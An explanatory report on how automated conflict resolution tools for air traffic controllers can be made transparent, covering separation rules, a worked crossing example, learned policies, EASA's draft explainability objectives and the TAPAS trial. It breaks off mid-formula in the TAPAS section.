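# Transparency of automated conflict resolution for air traffic controllers

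## Separating aircraft, and what it means to trace a resolution

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by watching them on a radar display, working out which ones will come too close, and telling the pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Automated conflict resolution is software that predicts these conflicts and computes manoeuvres to prevent them. Some programs follow rules that people wrote, some search for the plan that scores best on a stated measure, and some learned what to do by training in a simulator. The controller, who is responsible for the traffic, has to judge the result within minutes, sometimes seconds, and transparency refers to whatever makes that judgement possible.

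Little of this software is in daily use. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that researchers have worked on automating controllers' decisions for more than five decades, but that the tools in operations rooms predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts without suggesting how to resolve them.

### The controller's task

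En-route controllers handle flights in climb, cruise and descent between airports. Their airspace is divided into sectors, and in the UK an individual controller is responsible for each one. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed this work in two British operations rooms. Before an aircraft leaves a sector, its controller agrees with the next one on the heading and flight level (altitude in hundreds of feet, so FL 250 means 25,000 feet) at which it will cross the boundary. Controllers call this agreement a coordination, and they see a colleague who delivers the aircraft on a different heading or level as a bad controller. The starting point is the flight plan, in which the operator files a route as a series of waypoints, along with its preferred level for leaving the sector (*AirTrafficGen*, 2025).

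The controller acts through clearances. ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016), the procedures manual of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under stated conditions, while an instruction requires the pilot to take a specific action. Researchers on automation mostly use "clearance" for both, as is done here. Pilots read the safety-related parts back over the radio, and the controller must listen and correct any mistake at once, according to *ATC Clearance* in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. The aircraft keep moving during this exchange.

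Separation minima, the smallest distances the rules permit between aircraft, depend on the airspace and the equipment. Two aircraft need to meet only the horizontal or the vertical minimum, not both. Airservices Australia's *Separation standards* gives a horizontal minimum of 5 nautical miles (NM) in en-route airspace and 3 NM nearer to airports. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation* of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers sets 5 miles below FL 600 and 10 miles above it, and allows 3 miles up to FL 230 if conditions on radar coverage and display are met. The vertical minimum under ICAO's procedures is 1,000 feet below FL 290 and 2,000 feet at or above it, though regional agreements extend the 1,000-foot minimum to FL 410 in designated airspace. The automated systems discussed here mostly use 5 NM horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

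A conflict is a predicted loss of both kinds of separation at once. To find one, a controller or a program extends each aircraft's path forward and finds the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment at which the two are nearest, and the distance between them at that moment. If both aircraft hold a constant speed and direction, and *r* and *v* are the position and velocity of one relative to the other, the CPA comes after a time *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/(*v*·*v*), and the miss distance is the length of *r* + *vt*. Controllers already have a safety net built on such predictions, called short-term conflict alert. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes it as a warning that two aircraft will infringe the minima within a set time. TCAS, a separate system on board the aircraft, orders pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent.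 These orders are officially called "resolution advisories", but here an advisory means a resolution that software proposes to the controller, who may accept, change or reject it.

### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Two aircraft can be 50 NM apart and still be unsafe if only a future radio call will stop them from meeting, because the radio may fail, the pilot may mishear, or the controller may be busy when the call is due. Controllers therefore distinguish between maintaining separation, which means that the minima hold now, and ensuring it, which means that the minima will continue to hold even if the controller never speaks to either aircraft again.

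Trainees at NATS, the main British air traffic provider, learn the stricter standard from their first course. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work there, illustrate it with an aircraft that has to climb towards the level of another. The controller clears it only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. If the radio then fails, the pilot levels off there and the two aircraft stay separated. Clearing it all the way up and planning to turn it later might work equally well on an ordinary day, but safety would then depend on the second instruction. ICAO's procedures similarly require the controller to establish another form of separation before the existing one runs out. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) adds that an infringement of the separation minima counts as an incident even when the aircraft come nowhere near colliding.

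The distinction matters when testing software. Carvell and colleagues had college instructors grade Hawk, a rule-based program, on the simulator exercises that human trainees take. One summary for Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation, even though separation was maintained throughout. Hawk would have received full marks on a test that counted only losses of separation. To check for the stricter standard by computer, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* simulating each candidate plan for 15 minutes, assuming that no one receives further instructions.

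### Two aircraft at a crossing, and a third below

Suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, at the same level and both at 480 knots, or 8 NM a minute. Each is 40 NM from the point where their tracks cross. They are 56.6 NM apart, and if nobody acts they will meet in five minutes. They will breach the 5 NM separation minimum about 27 seconds before that.

Relative to B, A flies straight toward it at 679 knots. Because the two aircraft have equal speeds, turning A rotates this relative path by exactly half the angle of the turn. If A turns immediately, the miss distance is therefore 56.6 NM times the sine of half the turn angle. A 10-degree turn gives 4.9 NM, just short of the required separation, while 15 degrees gives 7.4 NM and 20 degrees gives 9.8 NM. Left and right turns give the same miss distances, but a right turn takes A behind B and a left turn takes it in front.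 A third aircraft, C, occupies the level 1,000 feet below B, so B cannot descend to that level to resolve the conflict.

Delay makes every turn less effective, because the distance that the turn has to work with shrinks.

| A turns | Distance between A and B | Smallest turn that keeps 5 NM | Miss distance with a 15° turn | Miss distance with a 20° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 56.6 NM | 10.1° | 7.4 NM | 9.8 NM |
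| after 1 minute | 45.3 NM | 12.7° | 5.9 NM | 7.9 NM |
| after 2 minutes | 33.9 NM | 16.9° | 4.4 NM | 5.9 NM |
| after 3 minutes | 22.6 NM | 25.5° | 3.0 NM | 3.9 NM |
| after 4 minutes | 11.3 NM | 52.5° | 1.5 NM | 2.0 NM |

These figures are for still air and an instantaneous turn. Wind, a slow reply from the pilot and the curve of a real turn all reduce the margin, which is one reason controllers do not plan for 5.0 NM.

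Suppose a program advises the controller, on screen, to turn aircraft A right 15 degrees, and the advice is sound. To know that it is sound, the controller needs answers to six questions.

1. Which conflict is this about? A and B, at the same level, five minutes from now, with a predicted miss distance of zero.
2. Which aircraft limit the choice? B rules out small turns by A, and C rules out the descent by B.
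3. Why this manoeuvre? Fifteen degrees is the smallest turn, in steps of five, that clears the minimum. Going right also gets it over with sooner: A passes its closest point to B after 4.4 minutes, against 5.8 for the same turn to the left.
4. What else would work? A left turn of 15 degrees, a similar turn by B, or a climb by either aircraft if the level above is free.
5. What follows? By the time A passes B it is some 9 NM south of its route. It needs a second clearance to get back, and it may meet other traffic or the sector boundary first.
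6. How long can I wait? A little over a minute and a half, after which 15 degrees is no longer enough.

Controllers call aircraft such as B and C relevant because they affect what A and B may do. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) defines relevant aircraft as the part of the traffic that materially constrains a safe and efficient plan for a chosen aircraft. The researchers have tried marking these aircraft on the controller's display. Aircraft become relevant to each other far outside the minima. A and B are relevant to each other at 57 NM because a controller will have to intervene.

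The fourth question is harder to answer than the example with three aircraft suggests. Kent and colleagues note that controllers usually give headings in steps of five degrees, which makes 72 of them, and that an aircraft can take any of about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. One heading or level change for each of two aircraft gives more than 8,000 combinations, far more than anyone would want to see. One established solution is to display the constraints instead of the possible resolutions. *Solution space path planning* (2026) reviews displays that mark which headings and speeds would lead into conflict and let the controller choose from the rest. It also reports that the control centre at Maastricht introduced a display for conflict resolution support in 2024. For aircraft A, a display of constraints would show a blocked wedge reaching about ten degrees to either side of its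 present heading. Another solution is a contrastive explanation, which shows the proposed manoeuvre beside one alternative. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a trial of this with navigators who supervise automatic collision avoidance on ships.

### Why the answerable person needs to know

Errors are the most obvious reason. Controllers already use tools that are sometimes wrong, and Procter and Rouncefield recorded how they cope. One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a detection tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another called the tool 90 per cent "spot on" and knew from experience where to be careful. Controllers can weed out false alerts because each alert names two aircraft, and anyone trained can look at those two and see whether they are converging. A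 bare clearance gives them nothing similar to check. "A, turn right 15 degrees" looks the same whether or not the program has misjudged C's level.

The same interviews could support the opposite lesson, that long experience with a conflict resolver might replace explanation. The controllers had learned where their tools were weak by using them and swapping stories with colleagues, apparently without needing to see how the tools worked. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool need not be perfectly dependable so long as its users can recognise when to rely on it. But controllers would need experience of the right cases. A false alert takes some attention and turns up many times a shift, so people learn its patterns quickly. A bad resolution moves real aircraft, and if the program is any good, it will be rare and will come in unusual traffic, where nobody has much experience. Procter and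 Rouncefield themselves expect explanation techniques to be critically important, because controllers have to connect an agent's odd behaviour with the circumstances that produce it before they can learn from it.

If the program stops or the controller overrules it, the controller has to take over a plan that aircraft may already have partly carried out. If the controller sees A heading south-east but does not know that the turn was made because of B, or that a second clearance was due to bring A back, they have to reconstruct the plan from the radar picture while the traffic moves.

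Turning A fifteen degrees to the right may also take it out of the sector at a point nobody agreed to. The controller then has to call the next sector to renegotiate, and will probably have to explain what the turn is for and whether another instruction would work. Under ICAO's procedures for handing over aircraft under radar control, the accepting controller must also know of any level, speed or heading instructions that apply to the aircraft.

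Finally, after an infringement, the controller will be asked what they saw and why the clearance seemed right, and "the computer proposed it" is a poor answer from the person responsible for the sector. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that "accountability presupposes transparency."

### What a learned policy is, and why its weights are not reasons

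With hand-written rules, some of the six answers are easy to get, because a person can read the condition that triggered a rule. An optimiser has a written objective, even if its plan is hard to follow. A learned policy has neither a readable condition nor a readable plan. It maps situations to actions, and this mapping is fitted by training, usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for the results.

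*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) uses an example small enough to describe completely. One aircraft must cross a square of airspace, 40 NM on a side, while avoiding a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 NM. The state, which is the information the program has at each step, consists of six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The program's three actions are to turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or hold the heading. The reward is a score in which the program loses 2 points for a step away from the target, 50 for touching the edge of the square and 200 for entering the zone, and gains up to 200 for leaving the square at the right place.

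A greedy program, which takes whatever scores best on the next step, would fly straight at the zone, so the program instead estimates the long-term value of each action. This Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the program can expect from now on if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses well afterwards. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. During training, the program compares its old estimate after each step with *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. It then adjusts its estimates to reduce the squared difference. Early in training it picks many actions at random, so that it also tries moves it would not otherwise choose.

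The estimates come from a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum on if it is positive. In this network, six inputs feed a layer of 128 units, which feeds a second layer of 128. The second layer feeds three outputs, one Q-value for each action. For one aircraft and one stationary obstacle, the network therefore has 6 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 3 = 17,536 weights, not counting one added constant per unit.

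Anyone who has the file can print out all 17,536 numbers and repeat the calculation to the last digit, but the printout contains no reason such as "the zone is ahead, so turn". Training adjusted the weights only to make the estimates more accurate and gave none of them a meaning. Each input reaches each output by thousands of routes, and how much a given weight matters depends on which other units are active. The outputs do not help much either. Suppose a policy trained on traffic like A, B and C gives 61 for turning A right, 58 for turning it left and 12 for doing nothing. A controller can tell from these numbers that right is slightly better, but not whether the three points come from a wider berth around B, a shorter detour or something to do with C, because the reward used in training had already added safety and efficiency together.

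The same sum can also train the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. A reward that penalises only actual losses of separation trains a policy to keep aircraft apart, but not to ensure that they stay apart if the radio fails. Kent and colleagues list opacity among the main obstacles to putting learned policies into service, because it makes them harder to verify and trust. They were arguing for their own rule-based planner, but Mehmeti and colleagues, who favour reinforcement learning, also call the black-box character of these models a significant challenge.

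### Transparency and traceability

There is no settled vocabulary for what is missing. NIST's framework treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as parallel concepts. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why, including what the decision means to the user. Procter and colleagues cite the same framework for "how" and "why", but call an agent transparent if it supports both explainability and interpretability. Mehmeti and colleagues use explainability for people's understanding of a system's internal workings and decisions in general, and report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, divides explainability by audience. The same display, such as one that rings B and C on the radar picture, could therefore count as transparency, explainability or interpretability, depending on the paper.

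Transparency here is the general term for everything that lets a controller see what a system responds to, what it intends and why. Explainability and interpretability appear only where a source uses them, and in that source's sense. None of the three words implies that the system is good. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, and Procter and colleagues found that controllers could understand an agent's behaviour well and distrust it because they understood it.

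Traceability is the narrower ability to follow a resolution back to the situation that prompted it and to the alternatives that were open. Kent and colleagues ask for something similar, which they call causal traceability, a record of what command the system issued, why, and when its logic determined that the command was necessary. The alternatives matter as much as the cause. Suppose two programs both advise A to turn right 15 degrees. The first evaluated a descent for B and rejected it because of C. The second cannot propose vertical manoeuvres and has never taken C into account. Their advice looks identical on the screen, and for now both are right. If C then leaves its level, the controller using the first program can know that descending B is now an option. If C instead starts to climb towards A and B, only the first program has a basis for changing its advice.

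## What regulators and controllers' organisations require

Europe has no binding rule yet on what conflict resolution software must show the controller. The EU regulation on air traffic services covers controllers' stress, fatigue and rosters, but does not require designers of their equipment to consider human factors. Makers of large aeroplanes, by contrast, have to show that a cockpit helps crews avoid errors and manage the ones they still make. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) points out this gap in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, which also sets out its expectations for machine learning in aviation.

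The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA addresses it to applicants, the organisations that will seek approval for a system, so that they know early what the agency is likely to want. Most of its numbered objectives begin "The applicant should", and many come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggested ways to show that a system meets the objective.

### How much authority the software has

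EASA sorts AI systems into three levels, according to how much authority people hand over to the software, and splits each level in two.

| Level | Who decides and acts | One of EASA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The user, with better information | A conflict probe that uses AI to analyse climb profiles |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | The user, with help in choosing | An improved landing sequence for arriving aircraft |
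| 2A, cooperation | The software may choose and act within a fixed division of tasks; the user oversees it and can override it | Conflict detection and resolution |
| 2B, collaboration | As in 2A, but user and software share a goal and can divide the work anew as they go | A virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The software; a person steps in only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones |
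| 3B, unsupervised automation | The software alone | Fully autonomous control of a sector |

The table lists conflict resolution at Level 2A, but an advisory can be at a lower level. If the controller reads "A, turn right 15 degrees" on the screen, agrees, and gives the clearance over the radio, the program has only helped with a choice, which is Level 1B. If the controller clicks to accept and the program sends the clearance to the aircraft by data link, the program has carried out an action, which is Level 2. The manoeuvre and the reasons for it are the same in both cases, and EASA's objectives on explanation would cover both because they start at Level 1B.

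A controller will notice the difference between 2A and 2B when they prefer another solution, such as turning aircraft B. The capabilities EASA foresees for collaboration include evaluating a solution the user proposes and negotiating over it, so a 2B system could report whether turning B would work. A 2A system only has to give feedback on what it has decided or done.

The user remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA considers that only Level 3 would require rethinking the present arrangements for accountability. But EASA also expects users to become less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions as systems gain authority. A controller could therefore remain fully responsible for a clearance while understanding less of it, and EASA argues for explanations largely to prevent this.

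EASA also limits how critical the software may be. Air traffic systems have software assurance levels from 1, the most demanding, to 4. EASA will at first accept parts trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, only at levels 3 and 4, and parts trained by unsupervised learning, which uses no such answers, only at level 4. Each system's safety assessment determines its level, so the limit does not exclude conflict resolution as such. But it gives designers a reason to keep a controller between the program and the aircraft, because a program whose errors went straight to the pilots would probably need a more demanding level.

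### What the controller needs to see

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with an "appropriate level of detail" and "appropriate timing". The appropriate detail and timing depend on the audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want to know how inputs lead to outputs and where the model performs badly. Controllers and pilots want to anticipate what the software will do and understand what it has done. EASA calls the information for controllers and pilots operational explainability and treats it as a human factors issue.

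For a learned policy with 17,536 weights, a chart showing which inputs affect which Q-values might help a developer, but a controller with five minutes before aircraft A meets aircraft B could not use it.

Under Objective EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might contain the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the training, the usual way the system reasons, the parts of the situation it took into account, any trade-off it made, and the sources of its data. For the advice to turn A, the goal is to keep A at least 5 NM from B, the relevant parts of the situation are B and C, and the trade-off is between a wide margin and a long detour. Knowing the data sources can change the controller's decision. If the program takes C's level from the flight plan, and C has since descended, a controller who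 knows the source can check the radar label, see that the level is free, and send B down instead of turning A.

EASA's list does not include two of the controller's six questions: what else would work, and how long the decision can wait. The list is only a first set of suggestions, so an applicant is free to add these two. But a system could cover every item on the list without ever showing an alternative to the right turn, and traceability requires the alternatives.

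Objective EXP-13 leaves the explanation's level of detail to the applicant, who should consider the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. The explanation should be short when there is little time. "B, same level, 5 min; C below" might be enough for A. A trainee on a quiet night could also see the comparison with a left turn. Under EXP-14, users would be able to adjust the level of detail themselves where the system allows customisation.

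EASA's reasoning about trust is more doubtful. It says that people who trust a system may accept fewer details, while those who distrust it may ask for more. This is a plausible description of how people behave, but using it as a design rule could backfire. A controller who has seen two hundred good advisories in a row is the most likely to accept the next one without checking it, and if the display has become less detailed by then, a bad advisory will be harder to notice.

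EASA's advice on timing is difficult to apply to conflict resolution. Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when an explanation becomes available, and under EXP-16, users should be able to request one, or ask for more detail, when they need it. EASA also counts what users learn about the system in training as a form of explainability, which it calls latent. It advises that the more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action, but it also states that in a time-critical situation the user gains nothing from an explanation in real time. Both statements apply to the turn for A, which is tactical and urgent.

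In the example, a 15-degree turn is enough only if it starts within the first 97 seconds, and the controller has to read any explanation, make the radio call and hear the readback before then. That leaves time to read a few words next to the advisory, but hardly a paragraph. In TAPAS, a trial of a reinforcement-learning conflict resolver, Spanish controllers under time pressure made little use of explanations.

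Other objectives deal with advice that the controller should not rely on. Applicants must declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they intend the learned part of the system to work, and the system should monitor whether it is still within that range. It should also compute a level of confidence in its outputs (EXP-07). There should be procedures and training for when this monitoring reports a problem (EXP-18), and the user should be told about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act (EXP-19).

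If the developers trained the program only on level traffic and C starts to climb towards A and B, the program should warn the controller that its advice no longer covers the situation. The controller needs to know that C is the cause and whether the turn that A has already begun is still safe, so "Confidence 62 per cent" would be a poor warning.

### Records for the investigator

After an incident, the people asking questions have days to find answers. EXP-09 requires a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain what the system did and how it interacted with its user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue as long as the system operates. The air traffic provider would use the data to monitor safety, the developer to check whether live traffic is drifting away from what the system was designed for, and official investigators to reconstruct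 accidents and serious incidents. Investigators should be able to put all inputs and outputs in order and find the moments when cooperation between user and system broke down. EASA adds that this may require recording the user's voice communications, or even images of what the user did at the workstation.

If A and B lost separation, such a record would contain the tracks of all three aircraft, the advice, and the time the controller accepted it. It might not show that the program had considered a descent for B and rejected it because of C, since a rejected alternative is neither an input nor an output. Investigators could recover some of this by rerunning the program on the recorded traffic without C to see whether the advice changes, but they would need the exact version that was running that day.

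EASA limits this guidance to official safety investigations, which are meant to prevent accidents, not to establish who was responsible. Controllers may worry at least as much about an employer's inquiry or a court case, where the same recordings could be used.

### The draft rules and the AI Act

EASA published its first draft rules on AI on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Much of the concept paper therefore carries over. EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* confirm that the draft keeps explainability for users and an initial limit on criticality.

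The draft also bars systems from learning while in operation. Developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled and documented change. This helps investigators replay incidents. It also helps controllers, because what they have learned about a program's weaknesses stays true until someone installs a new version.

The NPA differs from the concept paper mainly in legal form. The concept paper sets out what applicants can expect, while the NPA proposes specifications for the regulatory framework. These specifications are generic and will not apply to any particular branch of aviation until a second proposal connects them to the existing regulations. EASA intends to amend several of those regulations, including the ones on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment. The second proposal is the important one for controllers because today's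 air traffic rules have no human factors requirements for equipment, to which a duty to explain could otherwise be added.

EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September, comments on the first proposal had been closed for six months, and EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

The NPA does not cover reinforcement learning, the method behind most learned policies for conflict resolution, so there is no draft rule for policies trained with it. Issue 2 of the concept paper also left reinforcement learning for later, but EASA (2026) has since released draft guidance that covers it. This draft, Proposed Issue 03, also adds symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit base of knowledge) and Level 3, and was open for comment until 12 August.

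Conventional programs with hand-written rules, such as Hawk, are also outside the NPA, in their case because EASA leaves conventional software to existing standards. A controller looking at "A, turn right 15 degrees" needs the same answers whichever kind of program produced it, but under these drafts the duty to provide them would depend on how the developers built the program.

Proposed Issue 03 also uses "traceability" in a different sense. In conventional software, engineers can trace each behaviour to a written requirement. They cannot do this with a learned model, so EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the document's opening chapters. An engineer would show that an output arose within the limits for which the developers had tested the system. For A and B, this would establish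 that crossing traffic at the same level is the kind of situation the program can handle. The controller would not learn from this why A should turn right or whether B could descend.

The draft stems from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, which has been in force since August 2024. Its requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk include automatic logs, transparency towards those who deploy the system, and human oversight. The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which obliges the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents the NPA as its response.

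In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components covered by sector-specific EU legislation, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". Software that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as one, provided that its failure poses no risk to health or safety. Although a conflict resolver assists its user, this exception would probably not cover it, because a wrong clearance can cause a collision.

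The amending regulation extends the duty to take the high-risk requirements into account to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that it leaves aviation's own authorities and approval procedures in place. The requirements must first be applied through aviation law, which depends on EASA's second proposal, so neither the 2027 date nor the 2028 date is a straightforward deadline for makers of conflict resolution software.

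### A different route in the United States

The 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concentrates on the evidence needed for specific uses, with broader standards to follow. An applicant for approval of a conflict resolver would probably have to agree with the FAA on what to demonstrate for that system, without a general list of objectives on explanation like EASA's. This could produce requirements that fit conflict resolution better than "appropriate timing" does, but it also makes it harder for controllers to know in advance what they can insist on.

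The public debate in the United States has been about another kind of software. *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for software and AI technology for the FAA's Command Center. In *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NPR, the company's chief executive explains how the tool works and responds to public anxiety about it.

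The Command Center manages the flow of traffic across the country. When storms or congestion reduce capacity, its staff decide, often hours ahead, how to spread flights over airports and airspace. They do not issue turns to keep individual aircraft apart. A flow plan might send aircraft A around a storm, but if A then converges with aircraft B, the sector controller still has to find and resolve the conflict. A poor flow plan can cause delays or overload a sector, but controllers have time to notice the problem, and sector controllers still separate the aircraft. Controllers have much less time to correct a wrong turn given five minutes before a crossing.

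Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that AI will enter the airspace slowly and will at first give controllers information, without making operational decisions. He mentioned finding routes around or through bad weather as one use. Ryan's article does not mention any display or explanation that would accompany such a route. Even if controllers stay in charge, someone has to judge whether a suggested route avoids the storm and how it affects the sectors it passes through.

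### Override, responsibility and understanding

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has taken a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority", with full oversight and ultimate responsibility, and warned against rules that would give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system, and explicitly includes air traffic control in that demand. Controllers do a different job from pilots, and their federations may not agree with the association on every point, but both groups are accountable for what happens to aircraft, and the association's demands concern override, responsibility and understanding.

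The association and EASA disagree about override at Level 2, where EASA allows software to choose and carry out actions as long as the user can overrule it at any time. The association's wording would rule this out, because the user could only stop the decision, not make it. If a program turns A by itself and the controller objects 20 seconds later, A is already on a new heading, and undoing the turn takes another clearance, another readback and another check of the traffic. An advisory that waits for approval keeps A on its original heading, but the wait uses up time.

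The association links responsibility to authority, holding that people should answer for decisions they make themselves. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that professionals surveyed by EASA named liability and the limits of AI's performance among the risks, and that around two-thirds of respondents expressed reservations. Formal responsibility is a protection only if the controller's job leaves enough time and information to exercise it. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

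The hardest demand to meet comes from the association, which considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this excludes most neural networks. EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to open the black box, and wants applicants to address the remaining risk by other means. The British controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield interviewed manage this with their conflict detection tools, but it would be reasonable to ask more of software that proposes manoeuvres.

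### Can anyone test "appropriate"?

EASA's objectives leave applicants to define what "appropriate" means, including what makes an explanation relevant, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. EASA acknowledges that explainability must be made measurable before it can be assessed, and names five attributes for this purpose: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It sets no thresholds for them, but a regulator can still ask for evidence that the applicant's choices work.

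Relevance is the easiest to test because EASA ties it to a task, judging whether a decision is appropriate. An applicant could give controllers a mixture of sound and unsound advisories in a simulator, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they accept. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 advisories are sound. Without explanations, the controllers accept 64 of the sound advisories and 10 of the 20 unsound ones. With explanations, they accept 76 and 13. The explanations have made the controllers more willing to agree but have not helped them spot errors. An applicant who looked only at total acceptance, which rises from 74 to 89, or correct judgements, which rise from 74 to 83, would miss the three additional unsound clearances issued to aircraft.

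The applicant should look for appropriate reliance, which means that controllers accept sound advice and reject unsound advice, and must report the two separately. A questionnaire on trust would not measure this, although EASA names building trust as one purpose of operational explanation. Even a well-designed trial has a weakness, because controllers who meet an unsound advisory every few minutes will be on their guard, whereas in real operations they might meet one a month.

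A trial of the example could record how long controllers take to read, decide and speak, and how often they overrun the 97 seconds. The acceptable delay will vary, since slower or more distant aircraft leave more time and a conflict detected late leaves less. An applicant could therefore commit to a margin rather than a fixed delay, for example that in 95 per cent of cases the controller has finished speaking at least 30 seconds before the advice expires.

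A test of the level of detail is less conclusive. EASA wants the level to depend on the task, the situation, expertise and trust, which can combine in many ways. A level of detail that suits an experienced controller with three aircraft may not suit a newly qualified one with fifteen. Trials can cover a few such combinations, and the applicant has to argue that the level of detail is also appropriate for the others.

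EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no means of compliance. An explanation can be clear, brief and timely and still give a reason that played no part in the decision. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reports what in fact determined the output. Suppose the display gives aircraft C as the reason B cannot descend. A tester can remove C from the simulated traffic and run the program again. If the descent now appears among the options, C was probably the reason. If it does not, something else is ruling it out, and perhaps the program never proposes vertical manoeuvres. A controller cannot run this experiment during a shift, so the developer has to do it beforehand. The developer has to test many situations, because an explanation that is right about C may be wrong about the next aircraft.

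## TAPAS: a reinforcement-learning conflict resolver tested by Spanish controllers

TAPAS was a European research project in which Spanish air traffic staff worked with two machine-learning systems in simulation. One resolves conflicts between aircraft a few minutes ahead, and the other plans the flow of traffic a day ahead. The name stands for "Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System", where ATM means air traffic management. According to CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, the project started from the premise that operators must fully understand how an AI system makes decisions before they can trust it. After the trials, reported in 2022, Valle, Lema and colleagues concluded in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that solutions that work matter more than explanations in conflict resolution.

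SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, funded the project, which used SESAR's scale of automation levels. At levels 1 and 2, the software gives increasing support, but a person starts every action. At level 3, the system carries out its own decisions while a person monitors it, as CORDIS explains. EASA uses a different scale, on which a program that proposes a turn and waits for the controller's decision is roughly at Level 1B rather than SESAR's level 2. SESAR's level 3, where a controller monitors the system and can take over, is closest to EASA's Level 2A.

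### How the resolver chooses a clearance

*Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes the conflict resolver in detail. Every 30 seconds it receives new radar positions and flight plans and projects each flight up to 10 minutes ahead. If an aircraft is close to its planned route and course, the projection follows the plan. Otherwise it continues in the aircraft's current direction. For a climbing aircraft, the projection ends when the aircraft reaches the next flight level, which can take much less than 10 minutes.

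The program treats each flight as an agent that picks its own action, and all flights share one neural network. The network's inputs include the flight's altitude, course and speed, and the positions of its next four waypoints and of the point where it should leave the sector. The flights also form a graph, in which a line joins any two flights that the program predicts will conflict. Each line has data such as the time to the closest point of approach, the distances between the two flights at that point, and the angle at which their tracks cross.

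"Graph-convolutional" means that the network combines a flight's own numbers with those of the flights it is joined to. It does this twice, so that information can also arrive from a neighbour's neighbours. Training determines how much each neighbour counts. The weight that flight *i* gives to flight *j* is

α(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*(*i*)·*k*(*i*, *j*)/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q*(*i*)·*k*(*i*, *m*)/√*d*)

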